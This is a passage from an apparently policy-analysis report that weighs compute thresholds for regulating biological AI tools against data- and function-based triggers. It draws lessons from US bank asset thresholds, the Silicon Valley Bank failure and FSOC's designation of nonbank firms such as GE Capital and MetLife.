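RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify hazardous biological tools directly. They searched for tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and found more than 1,100 from 76 countries. They chose 57 of the most advanced for detailed assessment and gave each a composite score based on its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 received the highest rating, Red, and another 15 received Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action.

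Chan and colleagues report that 8 of the 13 highest-rated tools (61.5%) were fully open source. Part of that figure may come from the scoring method, which gives a tool a higher score for being easier to obtain. In this respect, the index measures risk more than hazard. A more useful finding is that misuse-relevant capability did not correlate with accessibility across the tools assessed, so developers were apparently not restricting access to the more hazardous tools more tightly.

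The index gives no evidence that the rating followed size. It did not score training compute, and the published summaries do not break down the ratings by compute or parameter count. Outsiders cannot break them down either, because the index does not name the 57 tools, which Manlangit and colleagues interpret as a precaution against misuse. Zakaria says that many biological design tools need only modest compute and can escape controls designed for frontier AI, such as limits on chip exports. If the Red tools resemble the rest of the field in size, most of them fall below 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with the full list could check this inference by estimating training compute for the 13 Red tools.

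### Whether a separate line rescues the size approach

There is a reasonable case for keeping compute as the measure but setting a separate threshold for each domain. If biological models become hazardous at a much smaller size than language models, a single number cannot suit both. Chemical safety rules likewise set different quantities for different substances. Within biology, larger models have often performed better. Epoch AI reported in an early analysis that protein language models had benefited greatly from more compute, and that xTrimoPGLM-100B outperformed the smaller ESM2-15B on most tests.

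But a separate line corrects only where the threshold sits. It does not help if compute is a poor way to rank biological models by hazard, and these models vary more than language models do. A large model that predicts protein shapes and a small one that predicts how a virus might escape immunity perform different tasks, so comparing their compute is little help in judging which is more hazardous. For this reason, Halstead expects compute to be a less reliable guide to risk for biological tools. By 2026 Epoch AI had also concluded that progress in biological AI seemed to depend more on data availability and quality than on compute, and that compute might matter even less for capabilities relevant to misuse.

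Growth in compute seems to have slowed as well. Epoch AI's early analysis found that training compute for biological sequence models had grown eight- to tenfold a year over six years. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, used a larger set of more than 360 models and found that compute grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021, after which growth slowed notably. The findings are compatible because the six-year average includes the fast early period. If developers can improve their models without much larger training runs, a fixed line will miss those improvements.

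The best evidence that data matters comes from experiments that left some of it out. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu, the teams behind the Evo and ESM models found that excluding datasets such as the DNA of viruses that infect humans greatly reduced performance on dangerous tasks and left useful abilities intact. Two models with almost the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in hazard.

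The effect also works in reverse. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data that had been excluded, and the model gained a modest version of an ability the exclusion was meant to prevent. If that training took 1% of the original compute, which is typical for fine-tuning, it would have added about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, barely changing the total and falling well below the 10^23 line on its own.

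This evidence suggests that most of the information about a biological model's hazard comes from its data and function, and that size adds a little. A compute line could still give regulators early notice of the few very large models that other developers are likely to build on. About one in five models in Epoch AI's 2026 database is a fine-tuned version of an existing one, and 58 of them build on the ESM-2 family. But a regulator who knows about a base model still doesn't know which of the models built on it are hazardous.

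### False alarms and the trouble with testing

Most models above the 10^23 line are probably harmless, which is a fair objection to it. Halstead thinks most biological tools pose limited risks, and about half of the advanced tools in the index needed no immediate action. Nobody has published hazard ratings for the models above the line, so the harmless proportion is unknown. But the order required only reports and few models crossed the line, so missing hazardous models mattered more than flagging harmless ones.

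Testing the models that a threshold catches is also harder in biology. Testers of a chatbot mostly check whether it will reveal dangerous information that experts already have. Testing a biological design tool may mean checking whether it can produce dangerous information that nobody has yet, and confirming this could require experiments on a potentially deadly organism. Halstead therefore recommends that governments begin by reviewing published research for evidence of dangerous capabilities. Such a review does not need a compute threshold to select models, and it could cover small ones too.

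Voluntary risk assessments have covered few biological models. Only about 30 of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 database (2.5%) have a documented risk assessment, and 60% of those are frontier language models. Of the more than one thousand other biological models, only about a dozen have one.

### Triggers based on data and function

An earlier proposal, *AI and biosecurity* (2024), recommended that regulation start with models trained with very large amounts of compute (for example, more than 10^26 operations) on very large amounts of biological data, or with less compute on especially sensitive data that is not widely available. Evo 2, trained with 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, would have needed about 46 times as much compute to meet the first condition, so the proposal would have covered biological models almost entirely through the second.

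In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Crook and Pannu (2026) go further. They sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much each type could contribute to dangerous capabilities in a model trained on it, and match technical restrictions to each level. At a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers had already endorsed controls on data. According to an estimate given in The Cognitive Revolution, the restrictions would affect about 1% of biological data.

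A data trigger shares one advantage with a compute trigger, because a developer knows what data it plans to use before training begins. But data is harder for outsiders to check, since a company that rents out chips may not see what its customers train on. Restricting access to the data partly solves this, because whoever holds the data can check who is asking for it. Access to data already on the internet can't be restricted this way, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that others can use such data to fine-tune a model whose developer had left it out. Pannu told Axios that there was no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks, so some developers were making their best guess.

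Restrictions on data could also slow the response to an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a researcher at the University of Virginia, raises this problem for the Biosecurity Data Levels. The sequences scientists most urgently need to share in an outbreak come from a dangerous pathogen, so the rules would need a way to release them quickly.

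Other proposals start from what a tool does. Chan and colleagues sort uses of AI in biology into tiers by capability, accessibility and possible consequences. General data analysis is in the lowest tier, and tools that could defeat the safety screening of DNA orders are in the highest. Protein design is in the middle, but moves up when the user also has access to DNA synthesis. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, similarly concentrates on tools that contribute to biological design and engineering, and sets aside many that only classify or interpret data. On its page *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, presents a framework that would base access to a tool on the tool's level of risk.

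Regulators would need better measurements to turn these tiers into law. Chan and colleagues call their tiers a heuristic, not a validated scoring system, and a 2026 forum post, *We need more empirical research on biological AI model*, says that some basic measurements of what biological models can do are still missing. RAND is building a successor to the index to assess new tools as they appear, with detailed results reserved for trusted government users. The new index could give regulators a list of hazardous tools to act on directly, including those far below 10^23 FLOP.

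## US banks and the $10 billion and $50 billion lines

American banks have had size thresholds for much longer than AI developers have, and every bank reports its total assets to regulators each quarter, whether or not it has crossed one. Economists can therefore study how banks behave just below a threshold, which nobody can yet do for AI models. They have studied the thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion of assets most. Congress set both in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009.

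### What the lines triggered and why Congress used assets

A bank that crossed $10 billion was supervised by a new agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It also had to run annual stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. And it lost income, because the act capped the fees that banks of this size collect from shops when customers pay by debit card. The cap cut those fees roughly in half.

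The duties at $50 billion related more to the danger that one bank's failure would bring down others. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists capital, leverage and liquidity requirements, stress tests, and a yearly plan for winding the company down if it fails (a "living will"). Stricter capital and liquidity rules began at $250 billion. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, supervises these banking groups.

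Total assets are a plausible proxy for that danger. When a large bank fails, the institutions that lent to it lose money, its customers may be unable to pay their own bills, and the hurried sale of its assets pushes down prices, which weakens other banks that hold similar assets. These effects tend to grow with the bank's size. Assets are also easy to observe. The Congressional Research Service report *Over the Line* finds that a simple size threshold is objective and transparent, and leaves banks little room to rearrange their business to get lighter rules, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. It also warns of "cliff" effects, where one extra dollar of assets brings a set of new duties.

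The exact position of the line is harder to justify. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017), each bank is only slightly larger than the next one down, and banks differ in many ways besides size, so no objective cut-off separates the dangerous banks from the rest. The act relied on a council of regulators to designate nonbank firms one at a time.

### How bunching measures avoidance

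Suppose researchers count the banks in each narrow band of assets. There are many small banks and few large ones, so the counts decline fairly smoothly as assets rise. The researchers fit a curve to the counts well away from the $10 billion line and use it to predict how many banks would be near the line if the line did not exist.

| Assets | Banks the curve predicts | Banks observed | Difference |
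|---|---|---|---|
| $9.5 billion to $10 billion | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| $10 billion to $10.5 billion | 90 | 60 | −30 |

In this invented example, the excess of 30 banks just below the line measures avoidance. The matching shortage just above it suggests that the extra banks would otherwise have been there. Banks might also cluster at $10 billion because managers like round numbers, so careful researchers check whether the cluster existed before the law. Economists have applied the same method to livestock farms.

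Bunching can also be used to estimate what a rule costs, assuming that only banks that would have been slightly over the line hold back. The curve predicts 90 banks in a band half a billion dollars wide, or 180 per billion, so 30 missing banks correspond to a band of 30/180 of a billion, or about $170 million. The largest bank that holds back would therefore otherwise have had $10.17 billion in assets. If each extra dollar of assets would have earned it 1% a year, it gives up about $1.7 million a year to avoid the rules. Banks that wanted to be larger than that chose to cross, so the rules must cost about $1.7 million a year.

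Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, built a full economic model on this reasoning and fitted it to data on American banks. They found that the Dodd-Frank rules imposed substantial costs, though significantly lower than banks reported. Banks have a reason to exaggerate when they complain about a rule, but they have to give up profit to stay small and avoid it, so their behavior is useful evidence of what the rule costs them. The method relies on banks being able to control their size. If many cross a threshold by accident, for example because customers deposit more than expected, there will be less bunching and the estimated cost will be too low.

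### Slower growth, then a jump

Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, used an event study, a method that infers investors' expectations from how share prices move when news arrives. The results implied that the act would impose higher net costs on banks above its thresholds than on those below. The study also found that banks just below a threshold increased their assets and total lending more slowly, and charged higher interest rates on some of their loans.

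Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, found that in the years after Congress announced the new rules, banks grew more slowly as they neared $10 billion and then faster as they crossed it. They slowed down mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, and sped up mainly by buying other banks.

This pattern makes sense if crossing the line has a fixed cost. For example, a bank with $9.9 billion of assets might earn 1% a year on each extra dollar but face $10 million a year in new costs and lost fees above $10 billion. It would have to add at least $1 billion at once to break even. Growing to $10.2 billion would bring in only $3 million a year, so the bank holds back, while buying a bank with $4 billion of assets would bring in $40 million.

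Bankers describe similar calculations at today's higher thresholds. 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on Reuters reporting, cites banks that estimate the cost of crossing $100 billion in assets at up to tens of millions of dollars a year. It also reports that banks with $50 billion to $700 billion in assets announced only 33 purchases of other banks in a decade. The banks' cost estimates are probably too high, given what Alvero and colleagues found, and there are other reasons for the shortage of mergers, including regulators' attitudes towards them.

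Advisor Perspectives' *Regional Banks Are Ripe for Mergers as DC Warms to Consolidation* (2025) counts six regional banks just below $100 billion and another five within $50 billion of the $250 billion line. These counts are suggestive but not evidence of bunching, because the article does not estimate how many banks would be in those ranges without the lines. An estimate from a smooth curve would also be very uncertain, because there are so few banks of that size.

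Regulators can reduce avoidance by adding duties in smaller steps. In 2019 they replaced the single class of large banks above $50 billion with four categories, so that a growing bank takes on duties in stages. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, a 2026 commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, examined the years 2016 to 2023 and found that the new framework reduced bunching. Dividing the duties this way gives fewer banks a reason to distort their size, though it does not make assets a better measure of danger. AI laws that impose most of their duties at one compute total could copy the approach.

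### Whether the banks became safer or only smaller

A bank that stays at $9.9 billion will do less damage if it fails than the same bank at $11 billion, so staying below the line lowers hazard to some extent. It is harder to tell whether each dollar of assets also becomes safer. Bouwman and colleagues found that risk-weighted assets also grew more slowly at banks just below the lines. Regulators calculate risk-weighted assets by counting riskier assets more heavily, so an ordinary business loan counts in full while cash may count for nothing. If growth in total and risk-weighted assets slows together, the bank takes on less risk overall but may be no safer for its size.

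The higher interest rates may or may not reflect riskier lending. A bank with limited room to grow may choose its most profitable loans, or it may lend to riskier borrowers who have to pay more. Slower deposit growth has no obvious safety benefit, since household deposits are among the most stable sources of bank funding.

Mergers are a clearer problem for anyone who wants the threshold to keep banks small. A $9.9 billion bank that would otherwise have grown to $10.2 billion may buy a competitor and reach $14 billion instead. The threshold then delays growth for a few years but makes the eventual increase larger. An AI developer that has decided to accept the duties above 10^25 FLOP would have a similar reason to train a model far above the line, although the rising value of larger models gives developers a strong reason to do that anyway.

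### Year-end reductions by the largest banks

Regulators already use more than assets to assess the banks whose failure would threaten the world economy. The Congressional Research Service describes a score that combines 12 indicators of a bank's size, its links with other financial firms, how hard its services would be to replace, its complexity, and how much of its business crosses borders. A bank with a higher score faces a larger surcharge, which is extra capital it must raise from shareholders or retained profits to absorb losses.

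Under the international rules, a bank that scores between 130 and 229 must hold extra capital equal to 1% of its risk-weighted assets, and one that scores between 230 and 329 must hold an extra 1.5%. The score has mostly depended on the bank's position at the end of the year. Suppose a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets scores 240 from January to November, then cuts its derivative contracts in December to reach 225. Its required capital falls by $2.5 billion, and it can build the contracts up again in January.

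Economists call this window dressing. Researchers at the Federal Reserve found that the largest American banks lowered their scores in the last quarter of the year, mainly by reducing derivatives, and economists at the European Central Bank found year-end reductions among European banks. The practice leaves the bank just as dangerous for most of the year. It can also make short-term loans harder for other firms to get when several large banks cut back at once.

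Averaging removes most of the reward for a brief drop. In the example, eleven months at 240 and one at 225 average 238.75, so the bank would keep the higher surcharge. The Federal Reserve proposed averages for American banks in 2023, and the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed them more widely in 2024. By 1 December 2026 the Fed was preparing to complete a revised surcharge framework, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

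Using 12 indicators therefore did not prevent gaming, because banks could adjust the ones that were easiest to change. Unlike these indicators, training compute is a running total, so a developer cannot reduce it in December and restore it in January. The $500 million revenue test in California's SB 53 is more vulnerable to this kind of timing because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

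### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology startups and the investors who funded them. Its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later, as startups deposited the money they had raised. SVB put much of this money into long-term bonds when interest rates were very low.

Bonds like these lose value when rates rise. A $100 ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year will sell for only about $80 if new ten-year bonds pay 4%. The Fed began raising rates in March 2022. Accounting rules let SVB record many of its bonds at roughly what it had paid for them, so its total assets did not show the full loss. A bank can wait for such bonds to be repaid in full if its depositors leave their money in the bank.

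SVB's depositors were unusually likely to leave. The government insures up to $250,000 per depositor, and 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured (Once, 2026, *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act*). Many belonged to companies that knew one another and shared investors. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities and said it needed new capital. Depositors withdrew $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the day after, according to a letter from members of the Senate Banking Committee. Together, these amounts were about 80% of its deposits. California's banking regulator closed SVB on 10 March.

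A bank with the same total assets as SVB, but funded by insured household savings and holding short-term loans, would have faced little risk from the same rise in rates, so total assets could not distinguish between the two. Uninsured deposits are not a sufficient test either. BNY Mellon and State Street, two large banks that look after securities for investors, also relied mostly on uninsured deposits and did not fail. SVB was so fragile because it combined depositors who could leave at once with bonds it could sell only at a loss.

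### The law that raised the line

In 2018 Congress raised the main threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. It allowed the Fed to apply some of the rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, which the Fed did in 2019 when it set up four categories of large banks. The categories also depend on other measures, such as cross-border activity, but their main cutoffs are fixed amounts of assets.

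| Assets | Under the 2010 act | After the changes of 2018 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Consumer bureau, cap on debit-card fees, the bank's own stress tests | The same, without the stress tests |
| $50 billion | Capital, leverage and liquidity rules, stress tests, living wills | Few duties |
| $100 billion | No separate step | Stress tests by the Fed, plus rules on capital planning, liquidity and reporting |
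| $250 billion | Stricter capital and liquidity rules | Stricter standards required by Congress |
| $700 billion | No separate step | Further rules, including daily reports |

At the end of 2022 SVB had about $209 billion of assets, more than four times the old line but below the new one. When it failed, federal officials feared that the run would spread. They used emergency powers to protect all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had about $110 billion of assets and failed the same weekend. The 2018 line was meant to catch banks whose failure would endanger the wider system, and it missed both of these.

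That does not show that the old $50 billion line would have saved SVB. The bank was already above $100 billion and the Fed was supervising it as a large bank, so the old line would have helped only if the rules SVB escaped would have changed its behaviour.

The Fed published its own review seven weeks after the failure and named four causes. SVB's managers failed to control their risks, supervisors did not fully understand how vulnerable the growing bank had become, they did not act quickly enough to make it fix the problems they had found, and the lighter rules adopted after 2018 impeded effective supervision. The Fed estimated that SVB would have fallen short of the full liquidity rule, from which the 2019 framework had exempted it. That rule requires a bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. But the Fed also conceded that "higher supervisory and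 regulatory requirements may not have prevented the firm's failure," as the ABA Banking Journal, published by a bankers' association, pointed out.

### Those who blame supervision

American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* goes further, arguing that the deregulation was largely unrelated to the collapse. The stress tests of the time offer some support. The Fed's scenarios assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis, which would have raised the value of SVB's bonds, so an earlier test might have made the bank look healthy. The argument is weaker for the liquidity rule, because a shortfall under it would have given supervisors a specific breach to act on a few months before the run.

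The Fed's inspector general also investigated, and according to Law360's *A Tale Of 2 SVB Reports* (2023), the resulting report was much more critical of the supervisory staff than the Fed's own review. It attributed the staff's failings to the lighter rules only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion of assets. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Fed's procedures often gave examiners no clear or measurable criteria for taking stronger action.

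The newest review of SVB's failure, which the Fed commissioned from the consulting firm Starling, places almost all the blame on supervisors. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, presented the first findings in September 2026. Once reports that Starling concluded supervisors knew or should have known about SVB's weaknesses by March 2022, a year before it failed. Examiners had come to believe that doing nothing was safer for them personally than acting and being wrong. Bowman said that the 2018 law's mandate to tailor rules to banks had not caused the delays.

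There are good reasons to treat this conclusion with caution. Bowman voted for the lighter rules in 2019. In a June 2026 letter, senators objected that Starling had close ties to Randal Quarles, who designed those rules as Bowman's predecessor (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The Fed has not released the full report, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. The findings therefore reinterpret existing evidence, although the inspector general had reached a similar view of the staff three years earlier.

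CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When Tailored Bank Supervision Becomes Structured Delay* argues, more convincingly, that the size tiers contributed by giving SVB a hidden grace period. A bank that moves into a higher tier gets new examiners and time to adjust to new rules. SVB was growing so fast that its risks worsened during that adjustment. Starling concluded that the supervisors were slow, and on this account the tiers were part of the reason.

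The evidence suggests that supervision was the main failure and that the raised threshold contributed. More troubling for anyone designing a trigger, regulators had much better indicators than total assets. Banks report uninsured deposits and losses on bonds, and Bowman's *Modernizing financial regulation* (July 2026) notes that examiners had dozens of findings against SVB still open when it failed. Supervisors did not act on this information because nothing obliged them to do so by a set date. The GAO has been examining triggers that would require early and forceful action when a bank engages in unsafe practices, whatever its level of capital.

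### Drift through inflation and growth

A fixed dollar line becomes stricter over time even if banks do not change. Suppose prices rise by 3% a year and the economy grows by 2% a year in real terms, so nominal GDP rises by about 5% a year. After seven years, a bank that started with $75 billion in assets and kept its share of the economy would have about $106 billion. It would have crossed a $100 billion line without becoming more important to the financial system.

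Regulators can correct for this by indexing, which means raising the line automatically in step with a published statistic. In the same example, indexing to prices would move the line to about $123 billion after seven years, and indexing to nominal GDP would move it to about $141 billion. A bank with $130 billion in assets would be covered under the first and exempt under the second. Indexing to prices makes sense if the danger depends on the real value of a bank's assets, while indexing to nominal GDP makes sense if it depends on the bank's size relative to the economy that would have to absorb its failure.

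American authorities have used or proposed both. In November 2025 the FDIC, which insures deposits, adopted a rule that raised many of its thresholds to reflect past inflation, reasoning that inflation alone should not change which banks a rule covers. The rule, published in December (FDIC, 2025), also adjusts the thresholds for consumer price inflation every two years, or sooner if cumulative inflation exceeds 8%.

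Bowman prefers to index the thresholds to nominal GDP, which she called "a simple solution" in January 2026, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* calculates that, in the Fed's 2019 categories, the $100 billion line would rise to about $142 billion and the $250 billion line to about $355 billion. Five banks would drop out of the category that begins at $250 billion, and two others, Synchrony and Flagstar, would fall below the lowest line for large banks.

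Reuters described a similar plan in September. According to 证券时报's account of that report, the Fed is considering raising the $700 billion line to nearly $1 trillion and the lower line for some requirements to about $150 billion. The Fed can change only the rules it added itself, so Congress would have to act to change the stress tests that begin at $100 billion or the stricter standards above $250 billion.

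Several members of Congress want to index the thresholds. Representative Andy Barr introduced *H. R. 6553* (House of Representatives, 2025) in December 2025, and it reached the full House calendar in February 2026. The bill would raise many of the thresholds in banking law and then adjust them every five years by nominal GDP, according to the summary in *TIER Act of 2025* (congress.wiki). Senator Katie Britt was preparing a bill on indexing in September, according to *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (Williams, 2026). Congress has also made one-off changes. A new housing law doubled, from $3 billion to $6 billion, the size below which certain banks qualify for an examination every 18 months instead of every 12, according to *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (Federal Reserve, 2026).

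Dollar thresholds need to rise with inflation and growth, whereas FLOP thresholds need to fall as algorithms improve. Banking regulators can calculate their adjustment from official statistics, but estimates of algorithmic progress differ far too widely to support automatic changes to a FLOP threshold.

Indexing keeps a line at the same relative size but cannot make size a better guide to danger. In testimony on 1 December 2026, Bowman said that fixed cut-offs can add to a bank's burden even when its relative size, complexity and risk are stable. EconoTimes reports that the Fed is developing a proposal to adjust its own fixed-dollar thresholds every five years, without a date for completing it. SVB's relative size and risk were far from stable. Its parent grew from $71 billion to $211 billion in two years. At that pace, a bank grows from $100 billion to $150 billion in about nine months,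 so moving the lower line to $150 billion would delay those duties by about nine months for a bank like SVB.

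## Insurers and the move from size to activities

A bank takes on new duties automatically when its assets cross a threshold. But the Dodd-Frank Act let the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators chaired by the Treasury secretary that the Act created, pick out dangerous insurers, finance companies and other nonbank financial firms one at a time. In 2012 the Council began by screening firms for size. In 2019 it dropped the screen and decided to look first for dangerous activities, whichever firms carried them out. International insurance supervisors made a similar change the same year.

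### How the Council could designate a firm

The Fed supervises designated firms and sets stricter rules for them. The Council can designate a firm on either of two legal grounds, which FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) quotes from the act. The first is that severe financial distress at the firm could threaten American financial stability, and the second is that the firm's size, concentration, connections or mix of activities could threaten it. Two-thirds of the voting members, including the chair, must agree. The act also lists ten factors to consider, such as the firm's leverage, its reliance on short-term funding and how closely other agencies already regulate it.

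Congress set no minimum size for these firms, but the Council needed some way to decide which ones to study. Under its 2012 guidance, which the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Final Rule on Designation of Systemically Important Companies* (2012) summarises, a firm went forward for closer study if it had at least $50 billion of assets and met at least one of five other conditions:

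- investors held $30 billion or more of credit default swaps on the firm, which are contracts that pay out if it defaults;
- it had $3.5 billion or more of derivative liabilities;
- it had $20 billion or more of debt;
- its assets were at least 15 times its equity;
- its debt due within a year was at least 10% of its assets.

FSOC estimated that fewer than 50 non-banks met these conditions. It eventually designated four, or about one in twelve if the true number was close to 50. The screen was the kind of filter that most writers on compute thresholds want.

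### GE Capital's retreat

The Council designated GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, in July 2013. GE Capital had $549 billion of assets, eleven times the screen, but much of the Council's concern was about how it funded them. It had borrowed $98 billion that lenders could soon withdraw, including $43 billion of commercial paper, short-term debt that companies sell to investors.

Many of the buyers were money market funds, which aim to keep each share worth $1 so that investors can treat the funds like bank accounts. If GE Capital had been unable to repay them, shares in several funds might have fallen below $1, and investors might have rushed to withdraw money from others. GE Capital might also have had to sell loans quickly, which would have pushed down the value of similar loans at other firms.

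The Council released the company in June 2016. FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) gives these figures:

| | End of 2012 | Early 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $549 billion | $265 billion | −52% |
| Commercial paper | $43 billion | $5 billion | −88% |
| All short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion | −86% |
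| Highly liquid assets | $57 billion | $77 billion | +35% |

In 2012 GE Capital's liquid assets would have covered 58% of its short-term funding, and by 2016 they would have covered it more than five times over. The improvement is smaller but still large when long-term debt due within a year is included. The company had $57 billion of liquid assets against $142 billion of such debts in 2012, and $77 billion against $57 billion in 2016.

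Total assets reflected little of this change. At $265 billion, GE Capital was still more than five times the Council's asset threshold, and it had far more than $20 billion of debt, so it would have gone forward for closer study again. The screen alone could not have shown that the company was less dangerous in 2016 than in 2012.

If GE Capital shrank to escape designation, it is a good example of avoidance that lowered the hazard. Better Markets' *FSOC’s De-designation of GE Capital as a Systemically Important Nonbank* (2016), a statement from a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, calls the release proof that the law was working. But General Electric gave four business reasons for selling most of GE Capital, none of which mentions the designation: the market had changed for large finance companies that rely on wholesale borrowing, some of the assets would be worth more to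 other owners, it was a good time to sell, and General Electric wanted a finance arm closer to its industrial businesses. Designation made wholesale borrowing less attractive, so it probably contributed to the decision, but these statements can't show how much.

The loans also still existed under other owners. GE Capital disposed of about $272 billion of assets, including $87 billion that went with Synchrony, a consumer lender that became an independent company. These disposals made the financial system safer if the new owners funded the loans more securely, or if none was large enough to cause the same damage by failing. GE Capital's parent, General Electric, also guaranteed most of GE Capital's remaining debt, which protected lenders unless the parent itself got into trouble.

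### MetLife and the likelihood of distress

MetLife, the largest American life insurer, became the fourth designated firm in December 2014. The Council has not designated another firm since, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 federal judge Rosemary Collyer struck down the designation. Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016) reports that she faulted the Council for breaking its own guidelines by not analysing how vulnerable MetLife was to financial distress. She also ruled that the Council should have considered what designation would cost the company, according to the Associated Press.

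In effect, the Council had measured MetLife's hazard, and the judge required it to measure risk. The Council's approach was defensible because the failures that cause financial crises are often unexpected. But a test of damage alone treats a soundly run insurer the same as a reckless one of the same size and connections. The soundly run insurer can then leave supervision only by shrinking or cutting its connections, even if it is very unlikely to fail.

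The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018. The other two designated firms, the insurers AIG and Prudential, were still under Fed supervision when GE Capital left it. The Council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no designated firms.

### The change of 2019 and its reversals

In December 2019 the Council replaced its guidance (Federal Register, 2019). Under the new guidance, the Council would first look for risky products and practices across the financial system and ask existing regulators to deal with them. It would consider designating a firm only if that failed. The Council also abolished the $50 billion screen, explaining that the screen had confused firms and the public and did not fit an approach that begins with activities.

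The Council also argued that designation distorts competition. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), a law firm, describes the concern that other companies could keep selling the same products without the added costs. Suppose designation forces one large insurer to charge 2% more for a type of savings contract. Some customers will buy the same contract from its competitors. The designated firm will then hold less of the risk, but the system may hold just as much. A rule that applied to everyone who sells the contract would avoid this.

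Of the 26 comment letters on the proposal, 20 broadly supported it and 6 opposed it. The count is weak evidence of the proposal's merits, because 16 of the letters came from companies or trade associations, many of which had an interest in avoiding designation. The opponents argued that the Council was needlessly limiting its own tools, though some accepted that an activities-based approach could suit certain cases.

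Under a new administration, FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) removed the priority given to activities so that the Council could respond to a threat whatever its source, but it did not bring back the size screen. The Council changed direction again after the next change of administration. In December 2025 the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, who sits on the Council, said that designating non-banks had been "misguided from the start" (SEC, 2025). In March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose a return to the 2019 approach, the U.S. Treasury announced.

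| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | Proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the Council starts | Firms above the screen | Activities | Depends on the risk | Activities |
| $50 billion screen | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weighs costs and benefits first | Disputed in court | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assesses the likelihood of distress | Disputed in court | Yes | No | Yes |
| Damage that counts as a threat | "Significant" damage to the economy | "Severe" damage | Substantial impairment of the financial system's support for the economy | "Severe" damage |

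The 2026 proposal's requirement on the likelihood of distress is slightly weaker than the table suggests. The Council says it would not have to find distress reasonably likely, because failures are hard to predict. It would use its analysis of that likelihood to judge how much a designation could help. The Council would also tell a firm under review what it could do to remove the threat, generally within 180 days.

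According to U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), Council members heard a summary of the public comments at their July meeting and would keep working on a final version. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026), which covers the next meeting, on 29 September, does not mention the guidance. The 2023 guidance therefore still appears to be in force, although the current members voted unanimously to propose replacing it.

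### The end of the international list

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, used to identify "global systemically important insurers" every year. It assessed insurers on several indicators, including size, so the list was more a judgement about whole companies than a size threshold.

In 2019 the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) completed a replacement called the Holistic Framework. The FSB suspended its list from the start of 2020 and planned to decide in November 2022 whether to restore it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Financial Stability Board Welcomes Insurance Holistic Framework*. The FSB ended the list in December 2022 (FSB, 2022) and reaffirmed that decision three years later (FSB, 2025).

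Under the framework, insurance supervisors collect data every year and look for risks building up across the sector. The IAIS also checks whether countries have adopted a common set of supervisory measures and powers to intervene. The framework still covers individual firms. According to the IAIS's *Holistic Framework* page, the annual update to the FSB includes risks concentrated at a single insurer and what supervisors did about them. A large insurer can therefore still attract individual attention without appearing on a public list that brings extra requirements.

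The IAIS (2022) reported that, after a three-year review, the FSB considered the framework a more effective basis for dealing with systemic risk than the list. The IAIS (2025) reported the same conclusion after a second review. These reviews deserve some weight because the supervisors have confidential data on insurers. However, the IAIS designed the framework and advised on both reviews, so the reviews were not independent. The results are also hard to judge from outside, because no insurer's failure set off a global crisis while the list existed, and none has since 2019.

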